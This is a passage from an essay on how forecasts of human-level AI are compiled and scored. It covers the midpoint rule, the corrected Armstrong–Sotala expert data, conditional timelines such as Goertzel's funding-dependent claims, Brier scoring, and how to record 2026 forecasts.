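Armstrong's midpoint rule works well enough for a narrow range, but badly when someone is expressing ignorance. Goertzel's "three to five years" of late 2024 becomes 2028, which is also the year given in *AGI Predicted Dates*, a set of course notes. But in a 1977 article found by Muehlhauser, John McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years", which has a midpoint of 2229. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which treats 5 to 50 years as the same distance as 50 to 500, would be 2027. McCarthy surely meant neither year. He also said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. This is a condition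 about ideas and money, and the midpoint rule has no step for recording conditions.

The rule does the same to Goertzel's claims. It records his 2008 statement that human-level AI could take 3 to 10 years with adequate funding as "2014". It records his 2010 offer to build an AI toddler in about five years for $25 million as a forecast of human-level AI in 2015. Armstrong pointed out that the collection had few forecasts of lesser AI or of superintelligence, and roughly as many of one as of the other. The errors from counting these as forecasts of human-level AI may therefore cancel in an average, but they don't cancel in one person's record.

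### What the database seemed to show

Expert forecasts in the database were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit, and that recent forecasts could well suffer from the same biases as those that had failed.

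They also tested Kelly's suspicion and found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those placed human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The cluster of forecasts at 16 to 25 years fits the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. A forecaster who chooses that distance can claim to be working on something important and will have retired before anyone can check the forecast. But Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figures weak evidence for such a preference. Early readers of their paper suggested that the non-experts had taken their dates from experts, in which case the resemblance between the two groups' forecasts doesn't count against the experts. Armstrong replied that forecasters very rarely quote one another, though people can pick up a date without quoting anyone.

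The failed forecasts are a small and unrepresentative group. In the early decades of computing, sceptics tended to argue that AI was impossible rather than a century away, so, as Armstrong noticed, their views never appeared on his graph of dates. The people who gave dates were optimists, and their dates were the first to pass.

### The corrections

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the result to a column about how each person had arrived at the forecast. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The 62 forecasts with that label were counted as expert, and the other 33 were counted as non-expert, including those from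 experts who had argued for their dates.

Kurzweil, Moravec and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Goertzel, who had spent over a decade running AI projects, was among the non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach was among the experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

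AI Impacts also cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single forecasts, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI. It added a few missing forecasts, bringing the total to 65. It then sorted the forecasters by field, and Armstrong used the same groups for a recount. The first two columns of percentages below are his, and the medians come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

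| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Predicted dates do seem to vary with forecasters' expertise, but the differences don't show whom to believe. The groups are very small. Of the forecasts made from 2000 onwards, AI Impacts had 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, and six from each of the remaining groups.

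AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year by which the forecaster implies AI is still less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they imply it is more likely than not. Someone who says AI will not be here by 2080 has given only the first year. Recording two years avoids a problem with the midpoint rule, which can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. But it can also give odd results, since someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets 3000 as the second year.

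On the same cleaned data, Armstrong's method gives a median of 2030 and the newer one gives 2033 and 2037. The means differ more, at 2046 and 2067, because a few extreme forecasts dominate them. The medians differ by only a few years, which is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, but that difference comes entirely from how people read the same statements.

### Where the conditions went

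Applied strictly, the two-year method should exclude many conditional timelines. A forecaster who gives AI an even chance in ten years if it is funded, but doesn't say whether it will be, has not implied that AI is more likely than not in any particular year.

If compilers enter such claims anyway, people who tend to attach funding conditions to their forecasts will look more optimistic than they are. This could explain part of the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, because AGI researchers were often seeking money and had reason to talk about what it would achieve. Nobody appears to have recoded the data to check this. AI Impacts has another explanation, that optimists are more likely to enter the field and to speak in public, and both could be right. Its *AI Timelines* puts the resulting bias at decades and describes it as stronger among AGI experts.

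Summaries of surveys can also omit conditions. Participants in the AGI-09 survey were asked for dates with and without extra funding, but AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists only the answers that did not assume extra funding. That is reasonable for a table of unconditional forecasts, but its readers would not learn that the survey had included a question about funding.

Leaving out a condition distorts a forecast more when the condition was unlikely to hold. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list with one column for the predicted year, gives 2059 for a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers and records in its notes the assumption of no major disruption to science. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used a similar assumption in its survey of 2,778 researchers. If a reader gives such a disruption a 5% chance, a 50% chance of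 AI by 2059 becomes at least 47.5% without the assumption, which is a small change. In the earlier example of a forecaster who thought funding unlikely, the chance was 50% with funding but 4.4% overall, so leaving out the condition makes AI look more than ten times as likely as the forecaster thought.

### One claim in two records

A compiler has to choose how to record a conditional forecast like the one Goertzel made in April 2001. He expected a first version of Webmind 18 to 24 months after his team found new funding, and a version competitive with people a couple of years later.

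| | As a plain prediction | As a conditional timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI competitive with people | The same |
| Date | About 2005 | About four years after the funding arrives |
| Condition | None | The team finds new funding |
| Result | Failed | Condition never met |

Recording the forecast without its condition attributes to Goertzel a claim he did not make. It would also distort the overall count of failed forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala had 15, so adding this one would make it a sixteenth of the total.

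Recording the forecast as conditional is accurate but, on its own, too lenient. Goertzel had already had three funded years at Webmind and had repeatedly expected to finish sooner than he did. A compiler who writes "condition never met" should also list those earlier forecasts, because they are the best evidence of how the new one would have turned out if the condition had been met.

### How to score them

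Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose that, for the same imaginary forecaster of 2001, no money came and no human-level AI arrived.

| What the compiler wrote down | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive by 2011 | 100% | 1 |
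| AI has an even chance of arriving by 2011 | 50% | 0.25 |
| AI's overall chance of arriving by 2011 | 4.4% | 0.002 |
| The funding will come | 5% | 0.0025 |
| AI will arrive by 2011, if the funding comes | 50% | No score |

The same person scores as completely wrong, no better than a coin toss, or nearly perfect, depending on which line a compiler keeps. The last line gets no score because its condition was not met, much as a bookmaker refunds bets on a cancelled match.

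Forecasters could avoid ever being wrong by choosing conditions that nobody will meet. The fourth line deals with part of this problem. Someone who had given the funding a 90% chance would score 0.81 on that line, so forecasters who present an unlikely condition as likely can expect a worse score. In October 2007 Goertzel told an interviewer that the funding seemed to be holding up. If he had given a probability and defined how much money was enough, anyone could have scored that remark as a separate forecast a few years later.

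A forecaster who admits that a condition is unlikely can predict anything about what would follow with little risk of being proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala make the related point that caveats make a prediction more likely to be true but less informative about the future. Because a timeline with an unlikely condition is similarly uninformative, readers should give the forecaster little credit for never having been wrong.

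### What to write down

A conditional timeline that someone else can check needs five things:

1. **The event**, described so that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who predicted an "Omega point" in 2040. His readers have to study the paper to work out what would count.
2. **The condition**, with a threshold and a start date. "Enough funding" has to become a sum, paid to particular people for a particular purpose from a stated date.
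3. **The probability of the event if the condition is met**, by a stated time after the start.
4. **The probability of the condition**. A second figure for the event without the condition would let readers calculate the overall chance.
5. **Early milestones** that should appear if the work is on course.

The milestones matter partly because feedback helps forecasters improve. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research showing that experts perform best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and much worse when they don't. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. A milestone after two years gives the forecaster earlier feedback and gives the funder a reason to continue or stop.

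Goertzel's statement of 2008, made in an online discussion, does only moderately well on this list.

| What to state | What Goertzel said | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human-level AI, with no test | Partial |
| Threshold | "Adequate funding"; he named $10 million and $1.5 million a year, but for lesser goals | Partial |
| Start date | None | Missing |
| Probability if funded | "Reasonably likely" that it could take 3 to 10 years | Words only |
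| Probability of funding | None | Missing |
| Early milestones | "Amazing results" in perhaps three years | Too vague to check |

Goertzel's willingness to accept a fivefold error makes the forecast even harder to test. He could have written a better version in a few sentences. To use invented figures, he might have said that if his team received at least $10 million a year for ten years, starting before the end of 2010, it had a 40% chance, within those ten years, of building a program that could do most office jobs. He might also have put the chance of such funding at 5%, and said that by the third year the program should be able to learn a new board game from a spoken explanation. With real figures, a compiler could have closed the entry at the end of 2010, marked the condition as unmet and scored the 5% funding estimate.

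His 2010 plan came much closer to a forecast that could be scored. It had a staff list, a budget, a five-year term and an intermediate goal that an observer could have tested with toy blocks. It still gave no probability of achieving toddler-level AI or of getting the funding.

### Forecasts made in 2026

People who compile forecasts now record probabilities more often than they did in 2007. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, uses median forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold. One entry gives a 50% chance that Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement will be AI-generated by December. Because that forecast has no condition, an event, a date and a probability are enough to record it. Some of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI are harder to record.

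In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall median date must therefore be later than 2050. It is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not match any one person's beliefs.

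This forecast does well on the list because it gives a probability for the condition and defines the event. The definition is stricter than Muehlhauser's, since the machine has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just match the median worker. The condition is unusual because nobody can bring it about separately from the event. It divides one hard question into two, whether AGI will come this century and, if so, when. Recording the forecast as "experts: 2050" and marking it as a failure in 2051 would be a misreading, because the panel's numbers leave about a 60% chance of no AGI by then.

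The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. People can affect this condition, as they could Goertzel's, but his required investors to do more than usual, while this one requires governments and companies not to hold the technology back. Like Goertzel's, it needs a threshold. The forecaster has to say how much of a slowdown makes the forecast lapse, somewhere between a company pausing one training run for a fortnight and a treaty stopping all large training runs for five years.

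Suppose a forecast of this kind gives AI an even chance of arriving by a certain year if nobody slows things down, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody will. If a slowdown can't make AI arrive earlier, the overall chance for that year is between 30% (if a slowdown always delays AI past the date) and 50% (if slowdowns make no difference). A reader who drops the assumption can therefore err only towards expecting AI too soon, as people did with "ten years if we really try".

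OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It could reasonably set that target whether it thought the chance of success by then was 80% or 30%. The event is also narrower than human-level AI, because a machine could do AI research well and be unable to do many other jobs. A compiler of forecasts should record March 2028 as a target, alongside Yudkowsky's 2005, and use another source for the probability that OpenAI will meet it.
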